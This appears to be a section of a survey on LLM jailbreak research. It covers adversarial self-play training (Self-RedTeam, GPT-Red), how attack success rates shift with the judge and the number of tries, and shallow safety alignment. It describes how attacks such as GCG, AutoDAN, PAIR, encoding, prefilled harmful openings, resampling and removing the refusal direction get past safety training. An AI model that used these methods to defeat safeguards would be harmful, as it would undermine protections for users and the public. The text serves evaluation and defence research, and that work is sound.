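Self-RedTeam was less effective than AdvGame against live attacks. Its training lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 55.5% to 33.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.8% to 45.2% on the 3-billion-parameter version. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time on the three Qwen models tested. Self-RedTeam's attacker had written only single prompts during training.

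### GPT-Red

In *GPT-Red* (July 2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report self-play on a much larger scale. OpenAI's attacker started from GPT-5.5, and training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. It was the largest safety training run published at the time.

GPT-Red's targets are closed models, so its results are only indirect evidence about open-weight ones. It also trained mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Wallace and colleagues say it trained less on jailbreaks.

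In each round, GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. An attack that breaks the rules of the scenario gets no reward. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't get a high reward by abandoning the task whenever something looks suspicious.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked that model in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. On one difficult class of attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Many other things changed between those two models, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain all of the improvement. Better evidence comes from a smaller controlled experiment, in which defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than defenders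 trained against a fixed one, and did so faster.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human competitors wrote for the 2025 event, except in one case that the researchers attributed to a grading error. This is a useful check because people wrote the attacks, but they did so before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt them to it.

When the researchers trained GPT-Red against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In an early run with nine fixed defenders, they tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which they take as a sign that GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. A collection of attacks found on other models may therefore miss the ones that would work on the model being tested.

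### Does the defender resist only its own attacker?

The main objection to co-training is that the defender may learn to recognise one attacker's methods and remain vulnerable to others. This is clearly a problem when a model is trained on a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences trained this way against attackers designed to beat them. A reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content. A genetic search raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, from 2% to 96%.

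Co-training is meant to avoid this by changing the attacks as the defender improves. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the types of attack used in training. Results for language models look similar. AdvGame's defenders did best against readable prompts, Self-RedTeam's did badly against long conversations, and the Microsoft defenders still had trouble with DAN prompts.

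There is also evidence that what a defender learns is more general than its attacker's tricks. Paulus and colleagues repeated AdvGame on Qwen with an attacker that learned to format its output but never got better at attacking:

| Test | Original model | Attacker that doesn't improve | Attacker that learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
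| DAN prompts | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

Most of the improvement came without a learning attacker, so it can't have depended on the particular attacks that attacker found. This is good for defenders but weakens the case for co-training, since the gain from training the attacker is fairly small on these tests. That gain might be larger against attacks that adapt.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts selected parts of a model's attention mechanism, also generalised well. It rejected 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when its training also included handwritten jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. Both versions refused about 10% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test.

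A more demanding test is to train a new attacker against the finished defender. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did this with five open-weight reasoning models. Their defence uses about 100 pairs of requests for each model, with every pair containing a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. Training makes the model process the disguised version as the original model processed the plain one:

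$$L = \sum_{\ell,\,t} \big\| h_\theta(x_{\text{disguised}})_{\ell,t} - h_0(x_{\text{plain}})_{\ell,t} \big\|^2$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and the label 0 marks the original model's state. The sum covers only the last few tokens before the response, which are the same for both requests. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained model should refuse the disguised version too.

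New GRPO attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models. This defence cut their success rate to near zero on three of the five models. A second defence, which trained the model's outputs on the same pairs, also worked against fixed attacks but was much less reliable against the new attackers. So training on a small, fixed set of jailbreaks can sometimes produce a defence that works against new attackers, depending on what the training changes.

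The near-zero rates may overstate the protection, because the GRPO attackers may have stopped improving without a first success to learn from. An attacker that started with more varied prompts, or trained first on weakened copies of the target as Jailbreak-R1 did, might succeed more often.

The closest result for co-trained defenders comes from prompt injection. *CoDeL* (2026) tested a co-trained defender, without retraining it, on two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. The attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in the first set and 12.4% in the second. The best alternative defence, Meta SecAlign, let through 18.9% of the first set.

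The live attacks on AdvGame are the best evidence that co-training protects against jailbreak attackers other than the one used in training. However, these attacks used standard methods with default settings, and Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests are too weak to establish robustness. Co-training seems to protect a model against many attacks that resemble those in its training, but it is much less certain how well the model would withstand a determined attacker who trained against the finished version.

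### Why the defence has to be in the weights

A company that hosts a model can add protection around it. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, a benchmark presented at the ACL conference, measured how much difference this makes. They ran 17 attacks on nine models and then re-tested 16 of the attacks with eight external defences, such as safety classifiers and reminders added to the prompt. None of the defences changed the model's weights. The last row is calculated from their results:

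| Attack | No added defences | All eight defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 16% |
| Average of 16 attacks | 51% | 7% |

The rates in the first column are high partly because the models answered 42% of the questions without any attack. The success rates also don't measure how many ordinary requests the defences would block. The drop is still very large, but it happens only if someone chooses to run the defence software.

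People who download an open-weight model can leave that software out, in which case only the model's own training could stop a jailbreak. They can also train an attacker against the exact model for as long as they like, because no provider can notice or limit their queries. If they find a weakness, the developer can release a better version but can't recall the copies people already have. OpenAI, by contrast, has trained each new production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors, and can move users of its service to the new model.

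Every copy of a co-trained model's weights keeps the added robustness, at least until someone retrains the model to remove it. Paulus and colleagues ran their live attacks directly on the trained models, so the fall in PAIR's success rate on Qwen from 45.0% to 7.2% didn't rely on an external filter. Every copy also keeps the tendency to refuse more harmless requests.

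## A 2026 re-measurement: how the judge and the number of tries change the success rate

PAIR's success rates on Qwen before and after AdvGame training come from one paper, which ran the same attack both times. Different papers usually use different judges and numbers of tries. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to avoid near-duplicates, and scored the responses with three judges.

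### What the rate counts

Suppose an attack gets up to *K* responses to each of *n* requests. Let *J* be 1 if the judge counts a response as a success and 0 if it doesn't. With *q* for a request and *y* for a response, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{t \le K}\ J(q_i, y_{i,t})$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one response to the request passes, so the ASR is the share of requests with at least one success within *K* tries.

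The attack success rate (ASR) usually means the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attempt achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the term misleading for this reason. For example, if a model gives three responses to each of four requests and three of the 12 responses count as successes, the ASR is 75% when they belong to three different requests and 25% when they all belong to one.

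### The StrongREJECT scoring rule

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The first was keyword matching. The second was a classifier that gives each response a risk score and was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was Qwen3-30B, a general language model, which followed scoring instructions from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

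Souly and colleagues wrote those instructions because many reported jailbreaks seemed to produce useless answers. They had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and the responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their rule therefore scores how useful a response is as well as whether the model refused:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

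The judge rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is, and the program rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them. A response rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

To test the rule, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses and took the median rating for each. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how well each judge's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse:

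| Judge | Average overstatement | Match with human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues argue that this happens because jailbreaks that prevent refusals also tend to make the model less capable. A judge that checks only for refusals gives these jailbreaks its highest scores. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that only the quality of its answers could change. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce lower-scoring answers from Dolphin and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

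### The same attacks under three judges

The average success rate across the eight attacks and three models was 68.3% by keyword matching, 20.0% by the classifier and 26.8% by the Qwen3 judge.

The judges' results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, including Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 62.7% by the classifier, both the highest of any attack, but 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge, the lowest of any attack. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses selected from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Such a response contains many harmful-sounding words and no refusal phrase, but it gives no help.

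The judges differ in more than strictness. DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction, and of its 150 cases, the classifier marked none as successes while the Qwen3 judge marked 56. The classifier may handle stories badly, or the Qwen3 judge may be too lenient with them. Human labels would be needed to tell which is wrong.

The Qwen3 judge is the most plausible of the three, but nobody has measured its accuracy in this role. Souly and colleagues tested their instructions with a different model, GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which it scored highest. It guided PAIR's search too, but this didn't obviously help PAIR, which succeeded in only 21% of cases by Qwen3-30B's verdict.

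The rule also made little use of its graded scale, which is meant to separate vague answers from detailed ones. On Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded on 64% of requests and had an average score of 0.6375, so nearly every success must have received full marks.

### AutoDAN's 60.8% and 4%

These are the results for AutoDAN, the genetic search guided by the model's token probabilities, beside those for the same requests without any attack:

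| Target and input | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, no attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| Vicuna-7B, no attack | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AutoDAN | 86% | 16% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, no attack | 8% | 0% | 0% |

On Vicuna, AutoDAN added 70 percentage points by keyword matching, 40 by the Qwen3 judge and nothing by the classifier.

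Liu and colleagues had originally reported 60.8% on Llama-2 by keyword matching, compared with 4% here. With 50 requests, 4% is two successes, and chance can't explain a gap that large. But the two tests differed in many ways:

- *Requests.* Liu and colleagues used all 520 AdvBench requests, many of them near-copies. The re-test used 50 distinct ones.
- *Helper model.* GPT-4's rewriting raised the original's success rate on Llama-2 by about 15 points. The settings listed for the re-test don't name a helper.
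- *System prompt.* Liu and colleagues ran Llama-2 without one. The re-test's settings don't say whether it had one.
- *Search settings.* The original carried the best 10% of prompts into each new round, and the re-test carried 5%.
- *Final response.* The re-test took one response to each finished prompt, with the model's usual randomness switched on.
- *Refusal phrases.* Liu and colleagues had added phrases to GCG's list, while the re-test based its list on GCG's.

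Nguyen and colleagues weren't trying to reproduce the original scores, so the 4% is not a failed replication. Their version of AutoDAN probably wasn't broken either, since it scored 100% on Vicuna. A system prompt is one possible explanation for the 4%, as it is for AutoDAN's low rate on Llama-2 in *HarmBench*. The two results together show that the 60.8% depends heavily on the set-up, but not which part of it matters.

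The judge alone can cause differences nearly this large. Liu and colleagues tested five models as judges on the same GCG responses and got success rates from 22% to 74%, while human judges gave 14%. The 74% came from GPT-3.5, which agreed with the people on only 24% of the responses, perhaps partly because blocks by OpenAI's content filter counted as successes.

### How successes add up over many tries

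Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 90 tries | 400 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
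| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attack that works once in a hundred tries can be reported as 1%, 60% or 98% effective without any change to the attack.

The formula applies to one request at a time, so it can't be used with only the average success rate across requests. Two models could each answer 20% of harmful requests on a single try, but one might always answer the same 20 requests out of 100 and never the rest, while the other has a 20% chance of answering each request on every try. After 49 tries per request, the first model's ASR is still 20%, while the second's is almost 100%.

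Chouldechova and colleagues saw something like this in Llama-2's chat models when they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Over most of the temperature range, the average success rate on a single try stayed at around 20%. But many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, so the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose.

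Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, as scored by the Qwen3 judge. A rewriting attack, with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, succeeded on 64%. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

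The second comparison is fairer in one way, because each attack could get at most five responses to a request. However, the rewriting attack lost four of its five starting points and still needed extra model calls to rewrite the prompts. DeepInception's 66% also illustrates the problem with averages, since five tries would have produced about 85% if every request had had a 32% chance per try.

### Asking the same question again

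If extra tries matter this much, an attack with many tries needs a comparison in which the plain request gets just as many. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests, unmodified, to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times. They kept the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, the program they used to run the model. With one response each, none of these requests had succeeded by any judge. With 100, the results were:

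| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 judge | 50% |
| Informal manual reading | about 42% |

By each automatic judge, repeating the plain request 100 times had a higher success rate than any of the eight attacks had on Llama-2 in the main test. The best of those attacks by the Qwen3 judge was DeepInception, at 30%. The attacks had only one to 25 responses per request, so this doesn't show that they are useless. But an attack that reaches a 50% success rate on this model with 100 tries may be no more effective than repeating the plain request 100 times.

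The 100% from keyword matching is close to meaningless, because a request counted as a success if even one response lacked a refusal phrase. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The manual figure is more reliable, but one person judged the responses without written criteria. If that figure is roughly right, Llama-2's training made harmful answers to these requests rare but not impossible. If every request had the same chance of success, about 0.7% per try would produce a 50% success rate after 100 tries.

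Chouldechova and colleagues got a higher figure under less ordinary conditions. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The requests came from an earlier version of Chu and colleagues' *JailbreakRadar*, in which the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't an exact comparison, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

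### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong, so even a rare error can matter in a long search like GPTFuzzer's. Using the judge's score to guide the search makes this worse, because the search favours high-scoring prompts whether the response is harmful or the judge scored it wrongly. If fooling the judge is easier than getting a harmful response, the search will tend to produce more and more prompts that fool it.

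A judge can look accurate in a test and still fail in a search, because real successes may be much rarer in the search. Suppose one response in 1,000 is truly harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. The judge classifies about 99% of responses correctly, but its precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes, is only 8%.

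Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found a similar pattern in real attacks. They attacked four open-weight models with five methods and flagged apparent successes with a small classifier trained to apply the StrongREJECT rule. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round, but it also says that the number of responses fell as the harm rating rose.) The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't work.

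Souly and colleagues had found almost no bias in the same classifier. The difference probably comes from the responses being judged. The earlier test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, whereas one of Schwinn and colleagues' attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at a request. On Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

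Schwinn and colleagues also tested four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier, on a sample in which half the responses were harmful. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label. The near-chance result shouldn't be applied to every use of a judge. People labelled only responses that a first judge had flagged, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

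HarmBench's classifier did much better on the 596 human-labelled responses that Gao (2026) used in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*. It caught 97.4% of the successes, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real successes, which implies that it overstated the number of successes by about 17%. Three general language models used as judges understated the number. They caught only 6% to 65% of the successes, although 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were real successes.

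Both papers recommend correcting success rates for precision. If the measured success rate is 80% but only a quarter of the responses the judge flags are real successes, the corrected rate is 20%. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add back real ones the judge missed. If a judge catches only 6% of real successes, the measured rate is already far too low, and the correction would lower it further.

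Schwinn and colleagues also suggest continuing the attack after the first flagged response to collect several for each request. If the judge's precision is 25%, a single flagged response has a 25% chance of being a real success. With ten flagged responses, the chance that at least one is real rises to 94% if the judge's errors are independent. They may not be, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones.

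### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must validly measure its quantity.

Their main example of a flawed comparison is between GCG and Generation Exploitation, a 2023 method by Huang and colleagues that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the best, while GCG drew only one response from its final prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one drug's survival rate after two years with another's after three.

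The two papers use "top-1" differently. GPTFuzzer's top-1 ASR is the success rate of its single best template, but Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attempt works, which is a much easier standard to meet.

Even when two tests count the same thing, errors by the judge can create a difference. Let α be the true success rate. The judge correctly passes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures, so the expected reported rate for a single try is

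$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true rate and a judge that is equally accurate on both. The error rates in this table are ones that produce their figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes passed (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures passed (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
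| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes more of its mistakes in one direction. The same problem can distort a comparison between two attacks, because the judge may mistake garbled or partly invented answers for successes more often than it does plain refusals. Using the same judge throughout is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

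The requests can also be invalid. In the benchmark by Chu and colleagues, some models answered over 80% of the requests about adult content without any attack. One of those requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would be unlikely to break any provider's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly allowed requests. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

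### Reporting more than the best setting

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the instructions given to the attacker model, and papers tend to highlight the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two extra figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the average setting falls short of the best one:

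$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one of the tested settings worked. They calculated both for PAIR and for bijection learning, an attack that sends requests in an invented code, using 100 HarmBench requests:

| Attack and target | Settings tested | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
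| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The best setting's success rate can therefore be too high or too low a estimate, depending on how many settings someone tries. For bijection learning on Mistral, it was five times the average, so someone who picked one setting at random would usually do much worse. Someone who tried all 36 settings would succeed on every request.

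Maple and colleagues take the high union coverage as a sign that different settings work on different requests, but extra tries may explain part of it. With one round each, PAIR's three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests to Mistral, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. If the three tries were independent, we would expect 49%. Running the best set of instructions three times would be a useful control, but they ran each setting only once. The judge also has at least 36 chances to make a mistake on each request when union coverage is measured over 36 settings.

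The mean has a weakness too, because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding ten settings in which the attack always fails would lower it without changing what an attacker could do. Readers need a list of the settings tested to interpret either figure.

### What a report needs to state

For someone else to interpret a success rate, the report needs to give at least the following:

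- *What counts as a success.* A response may avoid refusing, go along with the request, or give correct and usable help. These can produce very different rates from the same responses.
- *How many tries each request had.* This includes the responses drawn during the search and those considered at the end, as well as the rule for stopping. The number of calls to helper models and judges matters for cost.
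- *Which requests were used.* The report should say how the researchers chose them, whether they removed near-copies, and whether the search had already used the same ones.
- *How the target was set up.* The exact model version, system prompt and temperature can all change the result.
- *How often the judge is wrong.* Its precision and the share of successes it catches should come from human labels on responses to the attacks being tested, given separately for each attack and model. If the same judge guided the search, a different one should do the final scoring.
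- *What the plain requests achieve.* They should get the same number of tries and the same sampling settings as the attack.
- *How much the result varies.* This requires repeated runs of the whole attack and results for every setting tested. As Xu and colleagues point out, an attack can have a high success rate and still fail to reproduce consistently.

On Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded on 32 of 50 distinct AdvBench requests, compared with 12 of 50 for the plain requests. Each request got one final response at a temperature of 0.8, which counted as a success if Qwen3-30B scored it above 0.5 under the StrongREJECT rule. These details are much more informative than "64%" alone, but they still leave out the judge's error rates, a second run and a comparison in which the plain requests get as many tries as AutoDAN's search did.

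## What the success rates say about safety alignment

A high attack success rate has several possible explanations. Safety training may only make harmful answers less likely, so a long enough search will find one. Safety training may also work well for ordinary users and fail only when someone optimises against it. Or the rates may be high mainly because researchers attack weak models and use lenient judges. These explanations can all be partly true, and there is evidence on each.

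### Refusals without an attack

Safety training works on plain requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The base versions, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of them, while the chat versions did so for 0% and 2.1%.

Undoing this doesn't require optimisation, though. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered one and Claude v1.3 answered none. The paper then tried 28 attacks, most of them simple and handwritten. On both models, every request was answered under at least one attack. Trying 28 attacks is itself a small search, but the best single attack worked on 30 of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and 27 of those to Claude.

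Refusals can also weaken without an attack. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a harmless task, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the same training hardly affected Gemma.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that safety training lowers the probability of harmful output but can't bring it to zero. They draw on research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. Taken literally, their claim is true of every language model, because softmax gives every possible token some probability. The practical danger depends on how likely harmful answers are and how far a prompt can raise that likelihood. An answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance would pose no practical danger. In one test of Llama-2, sending each plain request 100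 times produced at least one harmful answer for about half of the requests.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to refuse. A prompt can make these aims conflict, for example by giving harmless-looking instructions about wording that leave no natural way to refuse. The researchers tested this by comparing two such prompts with altered versions. GPT-4 answered 8 of the 32 requests when the prompt ruled out common refusal phrases, and none when the rules were reversed. A prompt that asked for a willing-sounding opening worked on 7 requests, compared with 2 when the opening was a neutral greeting. These numbers are small, and neither opening worked on Claude.

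*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model's first round of training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests, GPT-4 answered 11 of them and Claude answered 12.

Both ideas fit the prompts that automatic searches find. AutoDAN's readable role-play puts instruction-following in conflict with refusal, and GCG's gibberish suffixes are unlike anything in a normal safety dataset. But the ideas are so broad that they could explain almost any successful prompt after the fact. Wei and colleagues could only test closed models from the outside, and they call their confirmation indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons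 for these failures as insufficiently understood.

The best evidence for mismatched generalisation is that safety training often works against the kinds of attack it covers but not against others. Claude v1.3, which seems to have been trained against harmful role-play, refused every role-play attack in the test, including ones that worked on GPT-4. But for each request, some other attack succeeded. Co-trained defenders have also done best against attacks like those in their training.

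### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which they call shallow safety alignment. They argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. To see why this matters, split a harmful response to a request *x* into its opening *o* and the rest, *c*:

$$P(o, c \mid x) = P(o \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, o)$$

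Training can make the whole response very unlikely by lowering only the first factor. The table shows the effect with invented numbers:

| Situation | Opening | Rest, given the opening | Whole response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow training, plain request | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |
| Shallow training, prompt found by search | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Deeper training, prompt found by search | 50% | 4% | 2% |

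If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, an attacker only needs a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely. GCG and AutoDAN search for such prompts, which may be why such a crude objective works as often as it does.

Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from several experiments on Llama-2 and Gemma. When they made the base Llama model start its response with a few words of refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. A model can therefore look safe even if it has learned little more than to start with a refusal. They also compared the probabilities that the chat and base models assigned to each token of harmful answers, and found that the two differed far more over the first few tokens than later. In another experiment, they supplied the start of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The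 result was harmful 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with 40.

Ordinary training data helps explain this. People don't write examples in which a response begins with harmful instructions and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this switch either, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful beginning and so never receives a penalty for continuing one.

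Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the gradient of the training loss with respect to that token's score *z* before softmax is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

The gradient is −0.99 when *p* is 0.01, so training changes the model a lot, but it shrinks to −0.01 when *p* is 0.99, and training then changes almost nothing. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict much of the rest, so most of the learning happens at the start. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where *p* approaches 1. In the Llama models they measured, however, *p* averaged only around 0.5 for later tokens, which makes the gradient about half its maximum, so the model should still learn something from those tokens.

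### What happens when the training goes deeper

If shallow training is the problem, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, using responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model helpful. These are the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
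| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Plain request, varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Plain request, varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

A fairly small change in training therefore made harmful answers much harder to find, with only a slight loss in general helpfulness. This suggests that developers can make these searches less likely to succeed. But GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, so shallowness explains only part of its success. The researchers also used standard GCG, and an attacker who knew about the new training might have chosen a better objective.

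Later work supports the diagnosis and has found other ways to deepen the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged safety training with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the start of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models' safety alignment as shallow. Its method has the model assess a request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of the training across the whole assessment.

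*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the problem mostly persists in reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer. In open-weight reasoning models of moderate size, the internal state at the first thinking token already strongly indicated whether the model would refuse, and the reasoning that followed rarely changed the outcome.

Other results suggest that depth isn't the only factor. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage inserted into a response could turn it harmful even after a long refusal. Someone who can only send prompts can't do this. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal states still distinguish harmful from harmless content deep into a response, even when the model doesn't use that information to stop producing harmful content.

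The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. That evidence doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added on top of an unchanged model.

### A single direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* looked for the source of refusals in models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token it processes. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found one direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and controlled refusal. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

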